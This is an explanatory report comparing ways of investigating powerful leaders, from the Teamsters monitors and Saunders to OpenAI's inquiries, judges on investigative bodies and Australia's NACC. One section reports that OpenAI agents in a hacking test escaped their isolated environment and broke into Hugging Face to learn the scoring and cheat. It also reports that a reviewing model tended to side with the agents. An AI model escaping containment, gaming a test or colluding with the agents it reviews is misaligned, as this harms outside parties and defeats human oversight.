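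In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 16 votes to 4 that Saunders's trial had been unfair. Prosecutors must prove their case without evidence obtained by forcing the accused to speak, and the court held that even the complexity of corporate fraud did not justify an exception. The court did not object to the interviews themselves. It repeated its earlier view that suspects do not need all the protections of a trial while inspectors question them, because inspectors find facts and do not decide guilt. The ruling also did not cover material that exists regardless of what the suspect chooses to say, such as documents seized under a warrant.

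Since Parliament changed the law in 1999, prosecutors in most criminal trials cannot use answers that inspectors compelled from the accused, unless the charge is an offence such as lying to the inspectors or the defence raises the answers first. Saunders's conviction stood because the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held in 2002 that the old statute had allowed the evidence.

Compelling a chief executive to answer questions can quickly establish what they did, which matters most if the company is still causing harm. But their own account may be the clearest evidence of what they knew and intended, and if it was compelled, prosecutors have to prove this by other means. The transcripts can weaken a prosecution even if nobody reads them to a jury, because they may influence other witnesses. The Iran-Contra convictions of North and Poindexter were overturned partly for this reason.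 *Saunders* did not extend to this indirect influence, but a cautious prosecutor would still want a separate team that has never seen the transcripts.

Investigators can also collect the documents first and question the leader last. This protects a possible trial but leaves the leader in charge for longer. The problem is smaller when the main aim is removal, because a disciplinary body that can act for "just cause" does not need a criminal court to accept its evidence. An investigator should therefore know before the first interview whether prosecution is a serious possibility.

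### The sources of the investigators' power

| | Teamsters | United Auto Workers | British inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Settlement of a racketeering lawsuit | Settlement after criminal convictions | Companies Act 1985 |
| Who enforces cooperation | Federal judge | Federal judge | Court, at the inspectors' request |
| Who pays | The union | The union | The government at first, with some power to recover costs |
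| Conduct under investigation | Racketeering, ties to organised crime, breaches of union rules | Fraud, corruption, breaches of union rules | Fraud, misconduct by managers, unfair treatment of shareholders |

The American unions accepted outside investigators because they had much to lose in court. The government had decades of evidence against the Teamsters and several convictions of UAW leaders. An organisation with no such record has little reason to sign a consent decree, so consent decrees work best after serious harm has happened. A statute can apply to any company from the day it takes effect, including an AI developer that nobody has successfully sued.

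Payment by the organisation protects an investigator from government budget cuts but creates other problems. Barofsky's law firm billed the UAW more than $25 million between 2021 and 2025, and a firm that charges for its work has a financial interest in finding more to investigate. Someone other than the leader under investigation therefore needs to check the bills. It must also be clear who pays for each task. The Teamsters' 1998 rerun election almost did not take place because neither the union nor the government wanted to pay for its supervision.

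The written rules matter most when an investigator accuses a leader of something that is not obviously a crime. The Teamsters officers could cite a ban on associating with mobsters, so they mainly had to determine whether an official had broken it. Retaliation is harder to judge because a president is allowed to reassign a colleague who is doing a bad job. Fain and Barofsky agree that Boyer lost his duties but disagree about why.

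## OpenAI: who has investigated its leaders, and with what powers

Inquiries into an AI developer's leadership are best documented at OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. Its own board, a law firm, a rival's lawyers, members of Congress and state attorneys general have each looked at part of what its leaders did, but it has no court-appointed investigator like the Teamsters' or the UAW's. The earlier inquiries mostly concern the personal conduct of Sam Altman, the chief executive. Most of the later ones concern ChatGPT's effects on its users, or a hack that OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) committed in July 2026. An inquiry into a product or an incident can extend to the company's leaders only if investigators ask what those leaders knew and decided.

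### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, without asking investors or staff. It dismissed him that November, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications".

Much of the case against Sam Altman came from colleagues. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, used internal messages and personnel records to compile about 70 pages of memos about Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The New Yorker. In late 2022, Altman allegedly told the board that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Helen Toner, a board member, asked for the paperwork and reportedly found that the panel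 had not approved the most controversial features. Altman disputes or does not recall several of the events in The New Yorker's account, and no court or regulator has ruled on them.

Sutskever, also a board member, both supplied evidence and voted on it. The board published none of the evidence when it acted, so staff and investors had little reason to accept its judgment. Staff revolted, Microsoft and other backers applied pressure, and Altman was back within days. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. The directors had the legal power to remove a leader, which many outside investigators lack, but they had no protection against losing their own seats after using it.

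### WilmerHale's review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. A committee of two directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw the review. Both had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back.

OpenAI announced the outcome in March 2024. It said the lawyers had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, not to worries about product safety or the company's finances. They concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his dismissal. The directors declared their confidence in him and returned him to the board.

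OpenAI published a summary and kept the evidence private, so outsiders could not check how the lawyers had dealt with particular allegations, such as Toner's about the safety panel. The main conclusion is also narrow, because conduct that doesn't require dismissal can still be a breach of duty or a good reason to doubt that someone should run the company.

A private law firm cannot compel anyone outside its client's organisation to talk, and the client decides what to publish. WilmerHale was in a better position than Edwin Stier at the Teamsters, because it answered to two directors instead of to Altman. But those directors had recently agreed to work with Altman, and a finding that he had to leave would have restarted the crisis that their appointment had ended. The lawyers may have been right, but the public knows what they found only from the company's account.

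### Altman's investments

In April 2026 The Wall Street Journal described Altman's efforts to have OpenAI back companies in which he had invested his own money. According to a follow-up Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, he had asked OpenAI to lead an investment in Helion, a nuclear fusion firm, and had asked the rocket maker Stoke Space whether it wanted to work with OpenAI on data centres in space. A deal with OpenAI could raise the value of his shares in either firm. Because he has no direct equity in OpenAI, he could in principle profit from a deal that was bad for OpenAI.

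In May James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman to ask for documents on OpenAI's governance and a briefing from a top executive. The letter was part of an investigation into conflicts of interest involving nonprofits. Comer said he wanted to ensure that charitable donations did not raise the value of companies in which an executive or board member had a stake. The committee can issue subpoenas, but it did not use that power in this letter.

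Around the same time, the Republican attorneys general of Florida, Montana, Nebraska, Iowa, West Virginia and Louisiana wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public. They said Altman "has a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest". OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, and they feared that state pension funds would lose money through any self-dealing. They asked the SEC to examine the company's filings closely and to find out more about the 2023 dismissal. The letter was a referral, so the SEC was free to ignore it. According to the same article, the agency was already bringing fewer enforcement cases against Wall Street under its chairman, Paul Atkins. Neither the committee nor the SEC is known to have published any findings.

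OpenAI gave its most direct answer in court, where Elon Musk, who helped found the company and now controls a competitor, xAI, was suing it and Altman. Musk alleged that they had manipulated him into giving tens of millions of dollars to a nonprofit, which they then turned into a business. OpenAI said that Musk had known about the plan, supported it and wanted control for himself. Taylor, by then chair of the board, testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his interests in other companies. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Altman had stayed out of recent discussions about a deal between OpenAI and Helion.

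Taylor spoke under oath, and Musk's lawyers could challenge him, so his evidence deserves more weight than a press statement. But he had overseen the review that cleared the way for Altman to stay, so he was partly defending his own judgment. Altman's decision to stay out of the Helion discussions solves only part of the problem, because the colleagues who do negotiate know that their chief executive has a stake in Helion.

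A lawsuit can uncover evidence that a letter cannot, because a judge can order each side to produce documents and answer questions under oath. However, the claimant chooses the questions, and Musk's lawyers had to win a case about his donations, with no duty to find out whether Altman was fit to run OpenAI. *Musk v. Altman* did not remove Altman, who was still chief executive in November 2026.

Musk's critics say he and other rivals are trying to turn regulators and the public against OpenAI. Comer had supported Musk's work on cutting government spending the year before. This is a reason to check the allegations carefully, but whether they are true doesn't depend on Musk's motives. Company records would mostly settle whether OpenAI considered a deal with a firm its chief executive partly owned.

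### Investigations into ChatGPT's effects on users

On 12 June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence. New York's attorney general sent it (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). The coalition asked for documents on advertising, techniques for keeping users engaged, health data, children and older people, and "model sycophancy", a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI had just filed confidential papers for its initial public offering (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*).

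OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and would engage constructively with the states. It also pointed to newer safeguards such as parental controls, according to The Indian Express' *US state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI*. The investigation is about products, but the subpoena also covers company policies. Such internal documents can show whether a manager released a feature after staff warned against it.

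Florida's attorney general had already opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April over a mass shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. ChatGPT had allegedly given the suspect advice on the attack. In early June the state also brought a civil lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Lyn reports that it alleges they "knowingly released an unsafe product and ignored warnings that it could harm users". To prove this against Altman personally, Florida would presumably have to show what he knew. By November, at least eight states were suing over harm to users. OpenAI responded to those suits that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

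The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents and can question witnesses. But since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president has been able to dismiss its commissioners at will, and both Altman and Musk are allies of President Trump. There is no evidence that anyone has interfered with the inquiry.

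### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack software, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They found a way to communicate with each other, escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. About 1,200 agents used a shared message board, and roughly 700 took part in the attack.

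Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and published an account of it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI employees found clues in their own logs that weekend. By the time the two companies spoke, Hugging Face had brought in the FBI, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July.

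### Six days on OpenAI's premises

OpenAI then invited in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

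The first visit was to last two days, from 29 to 31 July. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice in August, once to clear up questions about the data and once to fill gaps in it, for a total of six days across the three visits. OpenAI allowed them to look at records from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the records they read came from the last week. Press accounts, and METR's own summary of its focus, usually give the period under review as 7 to 13 July.

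OpenAI gave them a lot of material. They read, or had software read, around 1,300 complete records of what individual agents did and "thought", along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data, and OpenAI provided it several times. It also let them use its models far more heavily than customers normally can.

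The researchers' scope also excluded earlier incidents during training, how agents later broke into OpenAI's own systems, how OpenAI had conducted its internal investigation, and what it planned to change. They did not see the company's own report before it came out. They could study the agents' logs only inside OpenAI's offices, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, which carries a New York Times article.

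OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. For example, it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and the researchers had to paraphrase the rest. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth during the investigation.

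METR's review had two weaknesses that would worry anyone used to police oversight. First, the researchers had too much material to read in six days, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to analyse it. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR found that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. The researchers noticed no case of it deliberately misleading them, but they could not rule this out. Second, METR depends on companies continuing to invite it. The researchers write that they did not want to discourage other developers from asking for such reviews, and that this affected some decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions and deserve credit for disclosing this pressure, which an investigator with a legal right of entry would not face.

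Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said the review covered "arguably not even the most important parts" of the affair. He thought the agents' break-in at OpenAI itself was probably more informative about how serious the incident was and whether the company was fixing the problem. Ajeya Cotra of METR said the team's view had changed a lot over the six days, and that they understood some central points only on the last day. OpenAI replied that the collaboration set an important precedent and that it would use what it had learned to better support future investigations.

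The review and OpenAI's technical report both came out on 26 August. The company's report covers a longer period, and OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, checked its main findings. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the researchers' is 91.

Neither METR nor Redwood investigated OpenAI's leaders. The seven questions they had to answer covered the models, the instructions the agents received, and how the agents behaved, but not which managers had approved the tests, why nobody was watching, or whether executives had heard about earlier warning signs. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, who want a federal body to investigate such incidents, wrote soon afterwards that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise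 to do so. They added in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, names them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak says he was the company's technical contact for METR's investigation.

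OpenAI told CBS News that its own investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and had uncovered a pattern of misconduct. It said safety teams see internal material that requires deep trust. It did not name the organisation or say what the information was, but Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, the company had a legitimate reason to be strict, because its own agents had broken into that infrastructure a few months earlier.

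The researchers deny wrongdoing. In a joint statement they said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond "the mandates of our jobs". Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident, because of a technical error by OpenAI, and reported it within minutes. Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations". These accounts appear in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece Koch wrote with two other critics of the company. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he is not a neutral witness, but OpenAI has published no evidence that would settle the dispute.

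The timing made critics more suspicious. On 12 September Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. At the end of the month Brockman signed an agreement at the White House in which AI companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The dismissals came two days later. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, said it looked as though OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers".

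The law probably would not treat the three as whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, wrote on social media that California protects employees who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside their own company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He thought this was probably right, and withheld judgment on the dismissals until more was known. But an outside review by a private group depends on employees speaking frankly, and they have no legal protection if the company later decides that they said too much. Since October, OpenAI employees have had a reason to tell such a review less.

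### Subpoenas, a lawsuit and criminal investigations

State attorneys general did not need OpenAI's consent to investigate. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*). California opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena around the end of the month. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sought information about the Hugging Face breach and a range of other security incidents (California Department of Justice, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*). Delaware's Department of Justice also served a subpoena. It had approved OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business a year earlier (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*), which gives it useful knowledge of the company but perhaps also makes it reluctant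 to find that the new structure had failed.

On 16 November California sued OpenAI. Bonta alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by building and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its business practices and give up the profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI answered that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and shared information with Bonta's office.

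The complaint disputes that last point, alleging that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has ruled on the claim. The union monitors also had disputes over documents that a judge had to settle.

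California is suing the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, not any executive. But the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta as blaming "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth". A company's leaders set its culture, so the state's lawyers will probably want to question them if the case goes ahead. California also has a financial interest in AI companies, which have attracted so much investment to the state that they helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about half of that investment. This interest did not stop Bonta from suing, but it could still affect what the state accepts in a settlement.

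Florida sought a temporary order to stop OpenAI from working on its most advanced models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. The courts imposed similar oversight on the Teamsters after the union agreed to a settlement, whereas Florida was asking a judge to impose an overseer before a trial.

Two days after California sued, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over what she called the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". She would not name the other companies or the banks. NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents* notes that such an investigation does not necessarily lead to charges. Like Florida's investigation of the shooting, it targets companies. To charge an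 executive, a prosecutor would usually have to prove what that person knew or intended, which is difficult when an AI agent carried out the immediate act.

OpenAI cannot appoint or dismiss attorneys general, so they are much more independent of its leaders than WilmerHale or METR was. They are also politicians, most of them elected, who choose which cases to pursue. The table compares the main inquiries.

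| Inquiry | Subject | Who chose the investigator | Power to compel | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board, 2023 | Altman's candour | The directors acted themselves | Access to company records | A brief reason, without evidence |
| WilmerHale, 2023–24 | Altman's dismissal | Two directors who joined after it | None over outsiders | OpenAI's summary |
| *Musk v. Altman*, 2026 | Promises to a donor | Musk hired his own lawyers | Documents and sworn testimony, through the court | Testimony in open court |
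| House Oversight Committee, 2026 | Altman's investments | The committee's chairman | Subpoenas available, but it sent a request | The letter |
| Six attorneys general to the SEC, 2026 | Altman's investments | The SEC, if it acted | The SEC's own powers | Parts of the letter, through the press |
| 42 states, 2026 | Products and users | State attorneys general | Documents, by subpoena | OpenAI's confirmation of the subpoena |
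| FTC, 2026 | Risks to consumers | The FTC | Documents and testimony | Confirmation that the inquiry exists |
| METR and Redwood, 2026 | The agents' behaviour | OpenAI | None | A 91-page report, with redactions |
| California, 2026 | The breach and other incidents | The state attorney general | Subpoenas, then court orders | The complaint |
| Florida and Arizona, 2026 | Possible crimes involving AI | The state attorneys general | Criminal investigative powers | Announcements |

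## Judges, codes of conduct and removal: how the designs compare

Nobody planned OpenAI's various investigators as a system. Each public body in the table below did have its own design, although the International Criminal Court's panel and South Africa's Madlanga Commission each dealt with a single matter.

| Body | Who appoints it | Judges | Whom it can direct | What starts a case | Who decides on charges | Protection against removal or pressure |
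|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India: Lokpal | President, on the advice of a committee that includes the prime minister | Half the members | Federal investigators, in cases it has sent them | A complaint | The Lokpal | Removal for misbehaviour needs a petition by 100 members of parliament and a Supreme Court finding |
| England and Wales: IOPC | The Crown appoints the Director General | None | Police investigators, in directed investigations | A referral, or the IOPC's own decision | Crown Prosecution Service | A code of practice protects the Director General's independence from the board |
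| France: petitions commission | Three of the highest courts | All seven members | The prosecutor general | A complaint, or the prosecutor general's request | A separate commission of three judges | Five-year terms, and no minister helps choose the members |
| United States: independent counsel, 1978–99 | Three federal judges | The appointing panel only | Its own staff | The attorney general's request | The counsel | Dismissal only for good cause or incapacity, with review by a court |
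| South Korea: CIO | President, from two names proposed by a committee | No reserved seats | Its own staff, but it can take cases from police and prosecutors | Notice from another agency, or the CIO's demand for a case | The CIO for judges, prosecutors and top police; ordinary prosecutors for everyone else | The chief serves a single three-year term |
| ICC: panel in the Khan case | Executive committee of the member states | All three members | Nobody | The committee's request | No criminal charges; the member states voted on removal | Appointed for one case |
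| South Africa: Madlanga Commission | President | A retired judge in the chair, with two advocates | Nobody | The president's terms of reference | Ordinary prosecutors | Weak, since the president sets its deadlines and can amend its terms |

Only the first three can direct anyone outside their own staff, and that power does not come from having judges. The IOPC has no judges, yet it can reject the investigator a police force proposes. The ICC's panel was made up entirely of judges but could not order any extra interviews.

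The trigger can matter more than any other feature in the table. American law protected independent counsels well once they were appointed, but an attorney general could prevent the investigation by never asking for one.

### Judges as members

One reason to appoint judges is that a minister has more trouble dismissing an accusation as partisan when it comes from judges of several courts than when it comes from a political appointee. Another is that police and prosecutors are used to carrying out judges' orders.

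Judges spend their careers deciding which of two conflicting accounts the evidence supports. The ICC's panel frustrated almost everyone, but it refused to guess where the UN's evidence had gaps. A judge with a secure post also depends less on the government's favour. In France, judges sent Christine Lagarde to trial after the prosecutor general had recommended dropping her case.

Choosing investigators can draw courts into politics. The American judges who chose Kenneth Starr to investigate President Clinton became partly responsible for an inquiry that Democrats distrusted and that the judges had no power to supervise.

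Most judges also have little practice at investigating. They decide between cases that other people have prepared, and that job doesn't teach them whom to interview first or how to notice that a witness is missing. This matters less in France, which has a tradition of judges running criminal investigations. Elsewhere, a panel of judges will probably need a few experienced investigators, on its staff or among its members, to tell it when a police report is inadequate.

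If the case then goes to court, the panel members' colleagues have to rule on it. France's Cour de cassation supplies judges to both commissions that handle complaints against ministers, and it also hears ministers' appeals against the investigating judges' actions. In India, the Delhi High Court reviews orders from the Lokpal, a panel chaired by a retired Supreme Court judge. The High Court has overruled the Lokpal several times, so deference does not seem to be a problem there, but a suspect in either country could reasonably wonder whether the court would defer to the panel.

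### The *Heath* judgment

South Africa's Constitutional Court considered many of these arguments in *South African Association of Personal Injury Lawyers v Heath* (Chaskalson, 2000). A 1996 law let the president set up special units to investigate corruption and recover public money, and required a judge to head each one. Judge Willem Heath took charge of one unit in March 1997. By the time of the judgment, it was working on 221,580 cases in about 100 state bodies, with roughly 3 billion rand at stake. The unit could question people under oath and break down doors to search premises. It had to pass evidence of crimes to prosecutors, but could sue for lost public money itself in a special tribunal.

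In 1999 the president asked the unit to investigate lawyers who allegedly kept too much of the compensation due to road accident victims. An association of those lawyers went to court and argued, among other things, that a judge could not hold Heath's job. The government answered that the unit needed a head whose integrity was beyond reproach, and that a judge would also have the right skills.

South Africa's constitution does not expressly say that judges must stay out of executive work. A lower court had upheld Heath's appointment partly for that reason, but the Constitutional Court held that a principle implied by the constitution binds parliament as much as a written one. The association's lawyer had drawn six questions from American and Australian cases, and the court accepted them as relevant:

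- Does the work more usually belong to another branch of government?
- Does the executive control or direct it?
- Must the judge make decisions on policy instead of law?
- Could it entangle the judge in political controversy?
- Does it involve the judge in law enforcement?
- Will it take so much time that the judge can no longer hear cases?

The court declined to turn these into a fixed test. It said judges must weigh them in each case, along with any reasons why the work would not harm the courts.

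Most considerations weighed against Heath's position. Police, prosecutors and state lawyers ordinarily did the kind of work his unit did, and the president decided which allegations it would examine. Because the unit sued on the state's behalf, its head had to take the state's side. Heath had not sat as a judge in more than three years and might never do so again. Chaskalson accepted that the head of the unit needed integrity, but observed that "judges are not the only persons with that attribute". The court struck down Heath's appointment and the requirement that a judge head the unit, but suspended both orders for a year so that the unit could keep working while parliament changed the law.

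It also cancelled the president's referral. The allegation named no particular lawyer or act and did not distinguish theft from high fees, so the unit would have been on "a fishing expedition". A body with strong powers therefore needs a rule about how specific an allegation must be, and that rule has to bind whoever refers cases to the body.

The court in *Heath* said judges can ordinarily chair commissions of inquiry and approve search warrants, because both tasks consist of weighing information and reaching a decision. It left open whether a judge could do other work for a short time in an emergency. The government had suggested separating the unit's investigations from its lawsuits, and pointed out that New South Wales let a judge lead a corruption commission. The court did not decide whether investigation alone would have been acceptable, because the law combined investigations with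 lawsuits and the job had no end date.

It is far from obvious which non-judicial work judges may do. Australia's highest court, whose rulings Chaskalson discussed, has let judges authorise telephone surveillance but stopped one from writing a report for a minister about protecting land significant to Aboriginal people.

On the reasoning in *Heath*, a panel of serving judges could probably read an allegation and decide whether police must investigate it, since this is close to deciding on a warrant. France's petitions commission does roughly that. A panel comes closer to Heath's job the more it follows an inquiry from week to week, demands further interviews and decides whom to charge. This is a problem for the design of a directing body, because judges are least suited to the close supervision that would stop police from working slowly.

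### Retired judges

The Mail & Guardian reported that after the judgment Patricia de Lille, a member of parliament, said Heath should be able to resign as a judge and keep the post. Her suggestion would have met the court's main objections. A retired judge keeps the skills and much of the reputation, but no longer rules on the government's conduct and has no cases waiting. India reserves seats on the Lokpal for former judges as well as serving ones, and South Africa chose a newly retired judge to lead the Madlanga Commission.

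If the government appoints retired judges to the panel, a serving judge who hopes for such a post may hesitate to rule against the people who could offer it. A waiting period after leaving the bench, or an appointments committee without a government majority, would weaken that incentive. Choosing retired judges over serving ones also does not solve the problem of judges' inexperience in investigation. The public may still see the panel as a court, so a botched or partisan inquiry may damage the courts' reputation.

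### Codes of conduct for officials

The IOPC assessed whether Boris Johnson might have committed a crime as mayor of London, but it had to leave a possible breach of the code of conduct to the London Assembly. In the Australian state of New South Wales, the Independent Commission Against Corruption (ICAC), created under a 1988 Act, can consider both. It investigates officials and reports on whether they engaged in "corrupt conduct", a legal term that covers more than crime.

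Section 9 of the Act narrows a broader definition of corruption. According to Mondaq's *NSW Government Bulletin 14 May 2014* (2014), conduct cannot count as corrupt unless it could involve at least one of these:

- a criminal offence
- a disciplinary offence
- reasonable grounds for dismissing a public official
- for a minister or member of parliament, a substantial breach of an applicable code of conduct

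A substantial breach of a code is therefore one way to satisfy section 9, but the conduct must also fit the broader definition. Hiding a stake in a company bidding for a contract would presumably be a substantial breach, while filing a declaration a week late would not. NSW ICAC's *Annotated Code of Conduct for Members* (2024) states that a substantial breach by a member of parliament "may" be corrupt conduct, and sets out the factors the commission considers.

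The law must also recognise the code. A bill was needed in May 2014 to specify that a substantial breach of the Ministerial Code could count. In local government, a substantial breach of a council's code counts as a disciplinary offence.

Another part of section 9 covers conduct that would bring parliament into serious disrepute. This standard is much vaguer than a code of conduct, so the Act limits its use. Under the text reproduced by Sydney Criminal Lawyers, a law firm, ICAC can find someone corrupt on this basis only if it is satisfied that they broke a law other than the ICAC Act, and it must name that law in its report. Without this limit, ICAC could label a politician corrupt for behaviour that merely looked bad.

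A code gives officials similar protection from surprise, because they can read it before they act. The Teamsters' ban on associating with mobsters worked this way. The weakness is that a head of government who can rewrite the rules for ministers can narrow the definition of corruption without asking parliament to amend the Act.

### A code for the investigators

Investigators can have conflicts of interest as well. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) had to deal with one in its first week. On 6 July 2023, a royal commission, which is a public inquiry with legal powers, referred six public officials to the NACC. The inquiry had examined Robodebt, an unlawful scheme under which the government falsely accused many welfare recipients of owing it money.

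Paul Brereton, the head of the NACC and a former appeal judge, knew one of the six well. The NACC's integrity policy, which its chief executive signed that month, listed several ways to manage such a conflict, including giving the work to someone else, removing the person from related decisions, and limiting the information they saw. Brereton declared the conflict four times and delegated the decision to a deputy, Nicole Rose. In April 2024, Rose decided to take no action on any of the referrals. The NACC announced this in June and said Brereton had delegated the decision to avoid any perception of a conflict.

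The public objected, and the NACC's own watchdog, the inspector Gail Furness, opened an inquiry. She asked a retired judge, Alan Robertson, to establish what Brereton had done after declaring the conflict. Robertson (2025), in *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission*, describes a commissioner who stayed involved almost throughout:

- In July 2023 Brereton requested legal advice on the referrals. His instructions already suggested that an investigation might add little, since the royal commission had exposed the facts.
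- In August he told colleagues there was no need to redact the material he received. He thought it "important and appropriate that I be aware of what is happening".
- In October he told the panel assessing the referrals that a second inquiry would not appear to add value. He left the room before the decision, returned afterwards and called it the right one.
- He then edited the minutes of that meeting and, from March 2024, drafts of the public statement.

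The legal advice had been that the conduct of the person Brereton knew would count as corrupt if the royal commission's findings were correct, but that parts of the law were uncertain and the NACC might reach different conclusions on the facts.

Delegation within the NACC was a weak remedy because a deputy commissioner must by law comply with the commissioner's directions, even when using delegated powers. The NACC replied that Brereton gave Rose no direction about the outcome and could not affect her employment. But the head of an organisation who argues for one result in front of the whole panel can influence the decision without giving a direction.

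On 30 October 2024 Furness found that Brereton had committed "officer misconduct". According to Shepparton News, her report said that he should have "limited his exposure to the relevant factual information" as well as appointing a delegate. NACC (2024) said that the statutory term includes any mistake of law or fact, and that Furness had found neither actual bias nor intentional wrongdoing. Brereton accepted responsibility and compared the mistake to a judge's error that an appeal court corrects.

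The NACC was right that "misconduct" sounds worse than what Furness found. Brereton also faced a difficulty, because the referrals raised questions about the meaning of corruption that would affect all the commission's later work. However, he could have asked for advice on those questions without referring to the six people, and the commission's own policy already described the steps he needed to take.

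### The second decision

The NACC gave the matter to an outsider, the former High Court judge Geoffrey Nettle. In February 2025 he decided that every referral raised a corruption issue and that an investigation was in the public interest, according to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford additional information*. A different deputy commissioner, Kylie Kilgour, led the investigation, with Nettle as chief adviser. Brereton took no part and did not see drafts of the report.

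The investigators took evidence from more than 40 witnesses. On 11 March 2026, the NACC announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026). It found that Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials preparing a cabinet submission in 2015, and that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison. *Two found corrupt over Robodebt but Morrison cleared* (Kyabram Free Press) reports that the NACC did not plan to refer its findings to federal prosecutors.

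This outcome partly supports both decisions. Without the inspector, nobody would have made the two findings, and four people would have remained under suspicion. But Brereton had argued in 2023 that the NACC could add only a label, and so far the investigation has produced no prosecution. It also made no recommendations, because the government had already carried out the royal commission's. The process took 32 months, nearly 20 of which passed before Nettle decided there should be an investigation.

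Brereton later faced a second inquiry. AAP's *Anti-corruption boss urged to quit as misconduct probed* reported in February 2026 that Furness was investigating potential conflicts of interest from his defence work. He had not disclosed that he was still advising the armed forces' inspector general. In May he announced his resignation, three years into a five-year term. The Nightly's *Outgoing anti-corruption chief Paul Brereton being investigated over ‘personal conduct’ complaint* reported that he told a Senate committee he had "become a distraction", and that there was a further complaint about him.

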